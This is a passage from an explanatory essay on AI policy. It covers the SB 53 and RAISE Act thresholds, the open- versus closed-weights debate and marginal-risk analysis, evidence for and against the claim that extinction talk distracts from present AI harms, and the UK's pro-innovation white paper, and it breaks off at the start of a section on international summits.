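| RAISE Act, amended | Those with a model above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

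New York also set up an office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, to oversee developers. A federal law could still override both states' laws.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that a law about the largest models would miss small dangerous ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which also misses them, ignores how people use a model and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The main change was in what the law required. SB 53 does not make developers withhold a dangerous model, build in a means of shutting it down or hire an auditor, and its maximum fine per violation is at most a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed. Newsom's objection about size may have been sincere in 2024, but it cannot have been decisive, because he accepted a threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53.

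Unlike a spending test, a revenue test can miss a company that spends heavily but earns little. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. If it trained a model above the threshold, SB 53 would impose only its lighter duties on the company and the amended RAISE Act would impose none, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it as soon as it spent enough. None of these rules would cover a 50-person company that sells software for screening job applicants, however many people the software rejects.

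## What does the choice between open and closed models leave out?

SB 1047's opponents also complained that it would punish developers who give their models away. The complaint came from a separate argument over whether AI models should be open or closed. That argument is usually about whether a developer should publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its answers. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers and change it. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers and get back only the answers.

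### Six ways to release a model

Weights are only part of what a developer can release. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the parts of an AI system into three overlapping groups: the model itself, the materials that help outsiders judge its risks (such as training data, documentation and test results), and the materials they would need to rebuild it (such as training code and settings). Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, then described six release options:

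| Option | What outsiders get | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Google's image generator Imagen in 2022 |
| Staged | Bigger versions of the model over time | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | A web page or app where they can type requests | ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with limited retraining | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
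| Downloadable | The weights, but not everything else, such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, code, data and documentation | BLOOM, by a group of over 1,000 researchers |

Developers can also limit access to approved people, but this is unreliable once those people can download the model. Stability AI meant to let people try its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

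*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a "false dichotomy". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) still uses the two categories, as "reductive, but useful", because developers can't take back weights once they are published. A developer can cut off someone who abuses a hosted model, but not someone who has downloaded the weights. The binary question therefore suits a debate about misuse, but it is much less useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a model's biases came from its training data, because a downloadable model usually comes without that data.

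### The question becomes official

In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden put the choice between open and closed models to the government. He told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on powerful models "for which the model weights are widely available". To count as powerful, a model needed at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights). It also had to be good at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it was.

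The job went to an agency of the department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). In February NTIA (2024) published a request for comment, which received 332 replies. One of them, the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), drew on the success of open-source software, citing a review that found open-source code in 96 per cent of the code bases it covered. The comparison is limited because a programmer can read source code and spot a mistake, but nobody can check billions of weights that way.

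NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024), published on 30 July, summed up the advice in its title: monitoring, but no mandatory restrictions. In the full report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA concluded that the evidence could neither justify restrictions nor rule them out for good. It recommended that the government:

1. collect evidence, if necessary by making audits and disclosures compulsory;
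2. evaluate it, for example by measuring how long open models take to catch up with the best closed ones;
3. act on it, which might mean restricting access to some models.

NTIA admitted a weakness in this plan. Most research covers models that are already released, so proof that a model is too dangerous to release might come only after its release. NTIA's partial answer was to watch the best closed models for early warnings, since open models tend to match them within months or years.

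The inquiry was also narrow by design. The order had asked about open weights, and NTIA called policies for those models "specifically" the "touchstone" of its analysis. NTIA counted only risks and benefits that differed between open and closed models. That rule would exclude the use of copyrighted books in training if developers of both open and closed models did it. It would also exclude the unfairness of a hiring tool that was equally unfair on either kind of model. None of the four headline recommendations dealt with who owns the computing power behind the models.

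### More dangerous than what?

NTIA took its method from an idea called marginal risk, the extra risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. Most people who commented on the method supported it. Kapoor and colleagues had laid it out as six steps and worked through two examples:

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Faking sexual images of real people |
| --- | --- | --- |
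| 1. Name the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to attack | People fake images of acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | Free automated tools already find flaws | Photoshop and face-swapping already exist; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Existing defences | Defenders run the same tools, and companies pay people who report flaws | Platforms take images down, but the software is everywhere |
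| 4. Added risk from open models | No known case of successful use | Vast numbers of images; users can tune a model to one person's likeness |
| 5. Ease of defence | AI helps defenders, who have better access to their own systems | Hard, because some models run on a phone |
| 6. Assumptions | Defenders will keep having better tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

They judged the added risk low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. Asking whether open models are dangerous would have produced one answer for both. The comparison also suggested different remedies. It was no longer feasible to stop image models from spreading, but the authorities could act against versions tuned to make sexual images and the sites that hosted those images.

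Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the steps and found six incomplete. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, although they judged open models unfavourably on sexual images.

Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion about software has not held up. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. According to the report, an American developer had found that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, a closed American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Kapoor and colleagues did state the assumption that failed, and anyone who repeats their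 six steps today should reach a different answer.

### Small additions

Critics of marginal risk accept the comparison but worry about repeating it. Suppose that each new open model adds 5 per cent to the risk that existed before it, an amount that a regulator might accept every time:

1.05^15 ≈ 2.08

Risk can double over 15 releases without any single release looking alarming. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends that companies or regulators first set a tolerable level of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies don't share a baseline and often compare their models with their rivals', so the baseline rises as the whole industry takes more risk.

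One of the three conditions in NTIA's test was that a future open model must add risk beyond the open models already in circulation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects that comparison for open weights in particular, because a company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be unsafe but cannot recall weights it has released. However, NTIA also said that the existence of one unsafe model was no reason to publish another.

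A fixed limit would stop the baseline from drifting, but somebody has to choose it, and it does little once a model that exceeds it is public. If Zhipu's model exceeds the limit, withholding an American model that is no better at cyberattacks would reduce risk very little. Marginal risk is still the right measure for deciding whether to release the American model, while a fixed limit suits the first model to reach a new level of capability.

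*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a comparison made on release day can't settle how much harm will follow, because users keep modifying the model. It also finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with any baseline.

### The case on each side

Supporters of open weights have a good argument about scrutiny, because outside researchers can examine an open model directly. Some studies need an open model. Researchers simulating toxic speech online, for example, could not use a model whose safety filters removed it. Companies retire closed models, so researchers cannot repeat earlier experiments on them. Open models can also protect privacy, since a hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone. Businesses that build on open models depend less on a single supplier, and if they adapt their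 models in different ways, one flaw is less likely to affect all of them. Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may say to everyone who uses it.

The case against open models rests mainly on the loss of control, because no official can have a model switched off once its weights are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes how this happened to two closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide.

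Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, for a few thousand dollars in computing according to the House committees. People get around the safeguards of closed models too, but a company that runs its own model can screen requests and block accounts. The committees cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest financial institutions in autumn 2026.

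Much depends on how capable the model is. Publishing a model well behind the best closed systems has clear benefits and adds little danger. If a model can break into a well-defended network by itself, it matters much more that nobody can recall it after release. Defenders gain from such a model too, but a bank needs time to repair its systems, while an attacker can start on the day of release.

### What both sides took for granted

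David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker questioned the value of openness in the 2023 paper *Open (For Business)* and a 2024 *Nature* article. They argued that publishing models does little to spread power while a few companies own the computing power and the routes to customers, and that large companies can gain from openness because outsiders improve their tools for free. *Open, to What End?* (2026) summarises their position as being that real openness would extend to the computing power and labour that go into AI.

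Some figures support Widder, West and Whittaker, whose main concern is that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing. Meta used 3.3 million hours of chip time to train its Llama 2 models, which Kapoor and colleagues price at about $6 million. Publishing the weights spares others that expense, but a rival still has to rent or buy chips to train the next model, or to serve a large one to millions of people. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites findings that closed models had 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue, although open ones cost about a sixth as much to run. Kapoor and colleagues conceded the point about concentration, but only as a limit on the benefits of openness.

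The argument over weights also tends to skip training data. Without the data, outsiders cannot trace a bias to its source or check whether a model saw a test's questions during training. Weights do not directly reveal whose work the developer used, or anything about the people who labelled it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a long dispute over whether training data counts as part of an AI system's "source". In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, settled on a compromise that requires detailed information about the data but not the data itself.

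Neither side had a good answer on who is responsible for harm. Suppose a developer publishes a model, a stranger removes its safeguards and posts the result, and a small company uses that version to build a chatbot that gives a user dangerous medical advice. The developer never saw the change, the stranger may be anonymous, and the small company may not know what the stranger did. Solaiman reports that researchers in language technology split about evenly on whether people in their profession should be held responsible for misuse of a system after its release. Kapoor and colleagues found no settled division of responsibility between the developer and the user of an open model, and asked developers to be clear about which precautions they had left to others. That request is sensible, but following it is voluntary and would give the injured user no remedy.

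The EU's updated product-liability rules partly settle this question. A company that puts open-source software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, and a company that substantially changes a product counts as its manufacturer. The injured user in the example could therefore claim against the chatbot company. Software that people develop and share outside commercial activity is exempt.

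### An exemption and an objection

While the EU was negotiating the AI Act in 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and others asked for duties in proportion to what open developers could manage. The final Act partly exempts open models from the documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. To qualify, a developer must license the model so that anyone can use, change and share it, and publish the weights and information about how the model is built and used. The duties on copyright and summaries of training data still apply, because legislators recognised that weights reveal little about that data.

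The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude a model from the exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or requires the largest users to seek permission. Meta's Llama licence requires permission from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama models appear to fall outside the exemption even though almost anyone can download them. The exemption can also create problems for the small companies it is meant to help, because a firm that builds a hiring tool on an exempt model has high-risk duties of its own and may lack the documentation it needs to meet them.

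California's SB 1047 had no such exemption. In August 2024 the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that its shutdown requirement would devastate open-source development, since developers would fear that someone could switch off the models they built on. By then the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. As far as anyone knows, every open model of the day also fell below the bill's size threshold. Meta said it trained its largest, Llama 3.1, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold.

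The objection had more force for future models. A developer above the threshold would have had to take reasonable care that modified versions of its model didn't cause a catastrophe, unless the person modifying it spent more than $10 million on computing. Open developers would have found this duty harder to meet because, unlike closed developers, they can't watch for dangerous modifications. Wiener's supporters could fairly reply that this was intended, because developers shouldn't publish a model that would give strangers a catastrophic ability. That doesn't help a developer that is unsure whether its model has such an ability, and in 2024 the tests for that were still rough.

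### After DeepSeek

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025, and days later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call". At a House subcommittee hearing on it that April, a witness from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, offered eight ways to beat China, starting with embracing open-source AI. A year earlier, federal officials had been asking whether open weights were too risky to publish. Now the question was whose open weights the world would use, which made publishing them seem like an advantage and restricting them seem like help to a rival.

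Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-weight models. The government's other main tool is controlling chip exports. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that these controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a laboratory from publishing weights it already has. Chinese models meanwhile spread. Among research papers on language models that used a single model family in 2026, Chinese families made up 60.5 per cent of open-weight use, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 22 per cent of these papers, and OpenAI's open model in 0.7 per cent. Researchers aren't typical customers, but the House committees also found that American businesses widely use Chinese open models.

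On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open weights broadly. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. OpenAI soon did, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 in all. The signatories conceded that published weights cannot be recalled and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They also warned against concentrating AI's benefits in a few hands. Nvidia and Microsoft sell much of the computing power that open models run on, so they could sign that warning without giving anything up.

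Eleven days later the White House showed companies its framework for testing advanced models before release, which Trump had ordered in June. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models, though Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering adding open ones. Biden's order had singled out open weights for study, partly because users could remove a model's safeguards, while Trump's framework left them out of testing. The reason is partly practical, since the framework depends on companies volunteering, and in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said it was never the right tool for Chinese models. But the exclusion also covers American open models, whose makers might well have volunteered. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published the framework by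 mid-October.

Washington has not banned Chinese open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mixture of limits on government purchases, technical defences and support for American alternatives. Much of the pressure concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported a new Commerce Department rule in November as part of a clampdown on the methods Chinese developers rely on. A ban would be hard to enforce. As *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains, an American company can run a Chinese model on its own computers without sending the developer anything, so rules aimed at the provider have little to regulate.

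The House committees' report took up one of the neglected subjects, the difficulty of tracing modified models, as a problem of Chinese influence. Its foreword warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from, and one group of recommendations has the heading "Know What Is Running". The committees drew a comparison with the $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American phone networks. Researchers had raised the same difficulty years before, as a problem of who should answer for harm.

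## Has talk of extinction drawn attention from present harms?

SB 1047 and much of the worry about open weights concerned catastrophes that had not happened. Since 2023, some of the AI industry's harshest critics have argued that talk of AI causing human extinction reduces concern for people AI is already hurting. This claim is called the distraction hypothesis. If everyone is asking how to stop AI from wiping out humanity, a wrongful arrest may seem too small to discuss.

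### One sentence and its critics

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after Altman proposed licensing to the Senate, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named as signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The full list, in the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, also includes Congressman Ted Lieu and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

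A short preamble said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks. The organisers, in other words, believed that the risk of extinction was being neglected. Critics soon argued that AI's other harms were the ones being neglected.

In 2016, six years before ChatGPT, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, two scholars of technology and society, warned that fears about future machines could divert effort from the effects of existing ones. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* compared the extinction warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand". They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The philosopher Huw Price quotes both passages and replies to them in *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

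Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the case at more length in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed existing harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, software that cheats workers of their wages, and the traumatic work of labelling data. They accused companies of publishing research that served to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and dismissed the voluntary commitments the White House had secured that summer as toothless.

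Few of these critics explained how the diversion would work. The AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues did so in a Noema essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so one dramatic subject can draw in regulators, the public and researchers at the same time. Altman's licensing plan is a fair example of what the critics feared, since it was meant for future systems and would not have covered a flawed hiring program.

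### Why not worry about both?

Price's answer was a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers had warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail. Managers overruled them. For an acceptable level of risk from AI, Price looked to commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and called this a very crude upper limit. Applied to everyone alive, even that probability is alarming:

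8 billion people ÷ 10 million = 800 expected deaths

The usual objection is that this reasoning would let anyone stop anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replied that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. In one often-cited survey, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Price concluded that *Nature* lacked the expertise to dismiss such warnings.

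That is a good answer to the charge of fearmongering, but it doesn't settle the charge of distraction, because a danger can deserve attention and still crowd out other concerns. On distraction, Price mainly recommended that one community work on near and distant risks together, since sensible regulation must deal with both. Brauner and Chan had argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, in August 2023, that tackling AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction.

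Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in steps. On their reconstruction, extinction talk is supposed to have four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
3. It lets companies steer discussion towards future risks.
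4. It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

These effects are then supposed to distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each one had happened, whether extinction talk had caused it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI had risen nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they argued that ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation, and that it might explain the extinction talk as well. In their view, AI executives were prominent because their companies were rich, as was true of tobacco and energy executives. Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction argument was largely unsupported, though they granted that some trade-offs were real. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do little against a system that escapes human control.

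One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Their second answer also doesn't address part of the complaint. Rich companies would have had senators' attention anyway, but critics could say that extinction gave the companies a convenient subject to talk about.

### What people thought after reading the headlines

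The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. Nobody took part twice. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data.

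Each experiment assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits, depending on the group. The fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

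Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In the first experiment, they rated only how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment participants rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. In the third, they rated all three. The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the extinction headlines, with P values in brackets. A P value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect.

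| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe, 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
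| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 | – | **−0.42 (0.051)** | +0.11 (0.67) |

The P values in the table have been raised to adjust for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69, and at the usual cut-off of 0.05 about three or four would look significant even if none were true (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently lower people's ratings of present harms, and in the first study they raised them. People in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so, but they expected the impact of either to be about the same.

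In the second study, people who read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they occurred (a change of −0.42), which is close to what the distraction hypothesis predicts. The P value was below 0.01 before the adjustment and missed the cut-off by 0.001 afterwards, which is too close to call a null result. The third study, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of a random one of each kind, found a small change in the opposite direction. The most likely explanation is that the fall in the second study was due to chance. But half the people in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American, so the third study could not have detected an effect confined to Britain.

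The phrase "do not distract" in the paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than the data support. Hoes and Gilardi are about right when they write later in the paper that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

An experiment like this also can't test Hanna and Bender's claim, which was about regulators. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, whereas the public and Congress have had years of them. Participants could also rate everything highly, because one rating didn't limit the others. A committee chair, however, has a fixed number of hearing days, and a foundation has a budget. *Nature*'s editors and Richards and colleagues were worried about that kind of scarcity.

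*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, makes the same distinction. It counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether there are effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave well-documented harms in a "visibility gap". Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for deflating claims about AI, had gone further when the experiments came out. He wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, and that it had not held up for policy either, because safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's efforts. His main example was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous models.

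### Bills, grants and newspapers

Extinction talk does not seem to have used up legislators' time in California in 2024, when SB 1047 was the most famous AI bill in the country. The law firm Foley (2024) counted 38 AI bills that reached Governor Newsom that year. He vetoed SB 1047, the one about catastrophe, and signed about 18 others. According to The National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills into Law* (2024), one of them requires a contract to describe how a studio will use an actor's digital replica. Others dealt with deepfake pornography and with what developers must disclose about their training data. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* listed 694 AI bills in 45 states, 90 of them enacted.

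The count is impressive, but it overstates the case against distraction because most of the California laws were narrow. The bill that came closest to Hanna and Bender's concerns, AB 2930 on automated decisions, never got a final vote in the Senate. Newsom also vetoed SB 892, which would have set standards for the automated decision systems that the state buys, according to the Security Industry Association's *Update on California AI Measures* (2024). Both bills had determined opponents who were not thinking about extinction, so distraction is not needed to explain why they failed, though a crowded calendar may have played some part.

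Congress also took up present harms. In the months after the extinction statement, members introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, election interference, workers' rights and disclosure of AI-generated content. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Congress never voted on the licensing proposal. The strongest evidence that talk of extinction did draw attention from present harms is the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where three of the four round tables on risk were about catastrophic dangers.

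Funding is easier to measure than attention, and it grew for the organisations that were supposedly losing out. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Joy Buolamwini, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its grants to Hanna's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Foundations decide slowly, so some of these grants may have been planned before the extinction statement, and nobody knows what the groups would have received without it.

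Swoboda and colleagues also cite Google search data, which showed that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady. The analysis they rely on linked surges of interest in extinction with slightly fewer searches about copyright and slightly more for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other links were too weak to distinguish from zero.

The press gave extinction less attention than critics of extinction talk implied. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) classified the risks in news coverage from 27 countries. Harms to society came up most, followed by legal and rights-related risks, risks to people's thinking, and unsafe content. Existential risk came fifth and environmental damage sixth. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that in Sweden, articles about short-term risks increased much more after ChatGPT's release than articles about long-term ones, and most articles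 made no argument about risk.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage became more cautious and at times alarmist. There was also vastly more coverage, so a newspaper that ran more stories about extinction could also run more about facial recognition. The distraction hypothesis is most plausible where the total cannot grow, as with the days on a legislative calendar, but the evidence is thinnest there.

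### Campaigners who would rather talk about jobs

Some of the people most worried about extinction have concluded that they should talk about it less. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 campaign messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

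The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random from a set of 18, so they saw each message about three times. People who score messages one at a time tend to rate them all highly, but here they had to choose, which introduces some of the scarcity that Hoes and Gilardi's ratings lacked.

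Messages about jobs scored highest, with those about children close behind. Messages about weapons did modestly well. Existential risk had the lowest score overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds placed it fourth of the six themes. The wording of one message can greatly affect a theme's score. A single line about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health, which was about zero without that line.

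Trippenbach and colleagues write as members of the AI safety community who were themselves moved by warnings of mortal danger, and two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI risk. They recommend building support through concern about work and family, in the hope of creating "policy demand" for measures that would also reduce the larger risks. Their interest probably did not bias the result in their favour, since they in effect found that their own movement's best-known message doesn't work, but it does give them a reason to like the alternative. The test also measured only which message people preferred, not whether anyone went on to sign a petition or call a legislator. The focus groups suggested that concern about jobs might not lead to political action, because people cared a great deal about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own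 responsibility and not as a matter for politics.

The result is evidence against the strong form of the distraction hypothesis. If extinction is the least compelling message a campaigner can use, it probably did not capture the public's attention. The result does not count against the elite form, because a message that fails to interest most voters may still interest a senator or a billionaire donor.

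### Autumn 2026

Extinction became prime-time news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against personal attacks but argued that constant talk of the end of the world had made AI's existing harms worse. Gary Marcus had testified to the Senate in 2023 and signed the letter asking for a pause. A few days later the British science writer Ball (2026) stated the hypothesis in the headline of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. In November Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, also feared that nobody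 would be able to discuss anything else. Mollick agreed that people should worry about an apocalypse, but wanted a policy that encouraged companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

Polls from those weeks do not show that the public had forgotten about work. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. If the September warnings had displaced everyday worries, that figure should have dropped. Two polls six months apart are a crude test, since bad news about AI at work could have kept the figure up, but they support the same conclusion as the experiments.

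Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a survey from 24 to 28 September in which about eight in ten adults said the government should give high priority to each of two goals, protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans broadly agreed on both.

PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that Americans had also grown more concerned over the previous year about environmental damage, which no senator had asked about in May 2023. By early November 72 per cent of people in one poll opposed having an AI data centre in their community, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Data centres have power bills and planning applications, so local officials could vote on them without settling what AI might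 do to humanity.

By then, critics were also using talk of extinction against the companies. The distraction hypothesis had always relied on the assumption that fear of powerful AI helps the firms that make it. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* used the companies' warnings to argue that private firms should not control the technology at all, whether or not the warnings were true. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86 per cent wanted them to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

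In the midterm elections on 3 November, voters put living costs and health care well ahead of AI, EconoTimes reported. Living costs drew more attention away from displaced workers than talk of extinction did.

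## How did innovation against safety become the standard choice?

The people who warned about extinction and the critics who called this a distraction disagreed over which dangers should come first. Many governments instead weighed the danger a rule would reduce against the innovation it might prevent. Few politicians oppose innovation, so this comparison made almost any rule seem to sacrifice something they valued.

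### Britain's pro-innovation rules

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (formal policy proposal) published on 29 March 2023, was an early and clear statement of this framing. In the foreword, science secretary Michelle Donelan warned that "a heavy-handed and rigid approach can stifle innovation and slow AI adoption". The government set out five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions, which existing regulators would apply in their own fields without a new law or a new regulator. Ministers expected to make regulators take the principles into account "when parliamentary time allows", unless the voluntary arrangement worked. The Conservatives lost power in July 2024 without having introduced that duty.

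Officials argued that good rules help both safety and innovation. People who distrust AI will not use it, they said, so rules that reduce risks can increase demand. Companies had told them that gaps and overlaps between regulators made it harder to invest. Officials also said that product-safety law had led firms to invent safer products.

Even so, innovation remained the goal, and safety and fairness mattered largely because they would help people trust and adopt AI. American agencies had used ethics in much the same way in the strategy documents Schiff read. This reasoning protects customers better than it protects other people. If a landlord's software wrongly rejects a tenant, the software company loses no business from her distrust, because the landlord is the customer.

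The government also said that its proposals would not cover access to data, computing power, sustainability, or the balance between the rights of creators and those of AI developers, though it called these subjects important. Copyright came up again in 2025, when the House of Lords voted several times to amend a data bill so that AI companies would have to disclose the copyrighted works they trained on. The government had the amendments removed and promised reports on the subject instead.

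### Four summits

Britain also started a series of international summits on AI, and their names alone show how the agenda changed:

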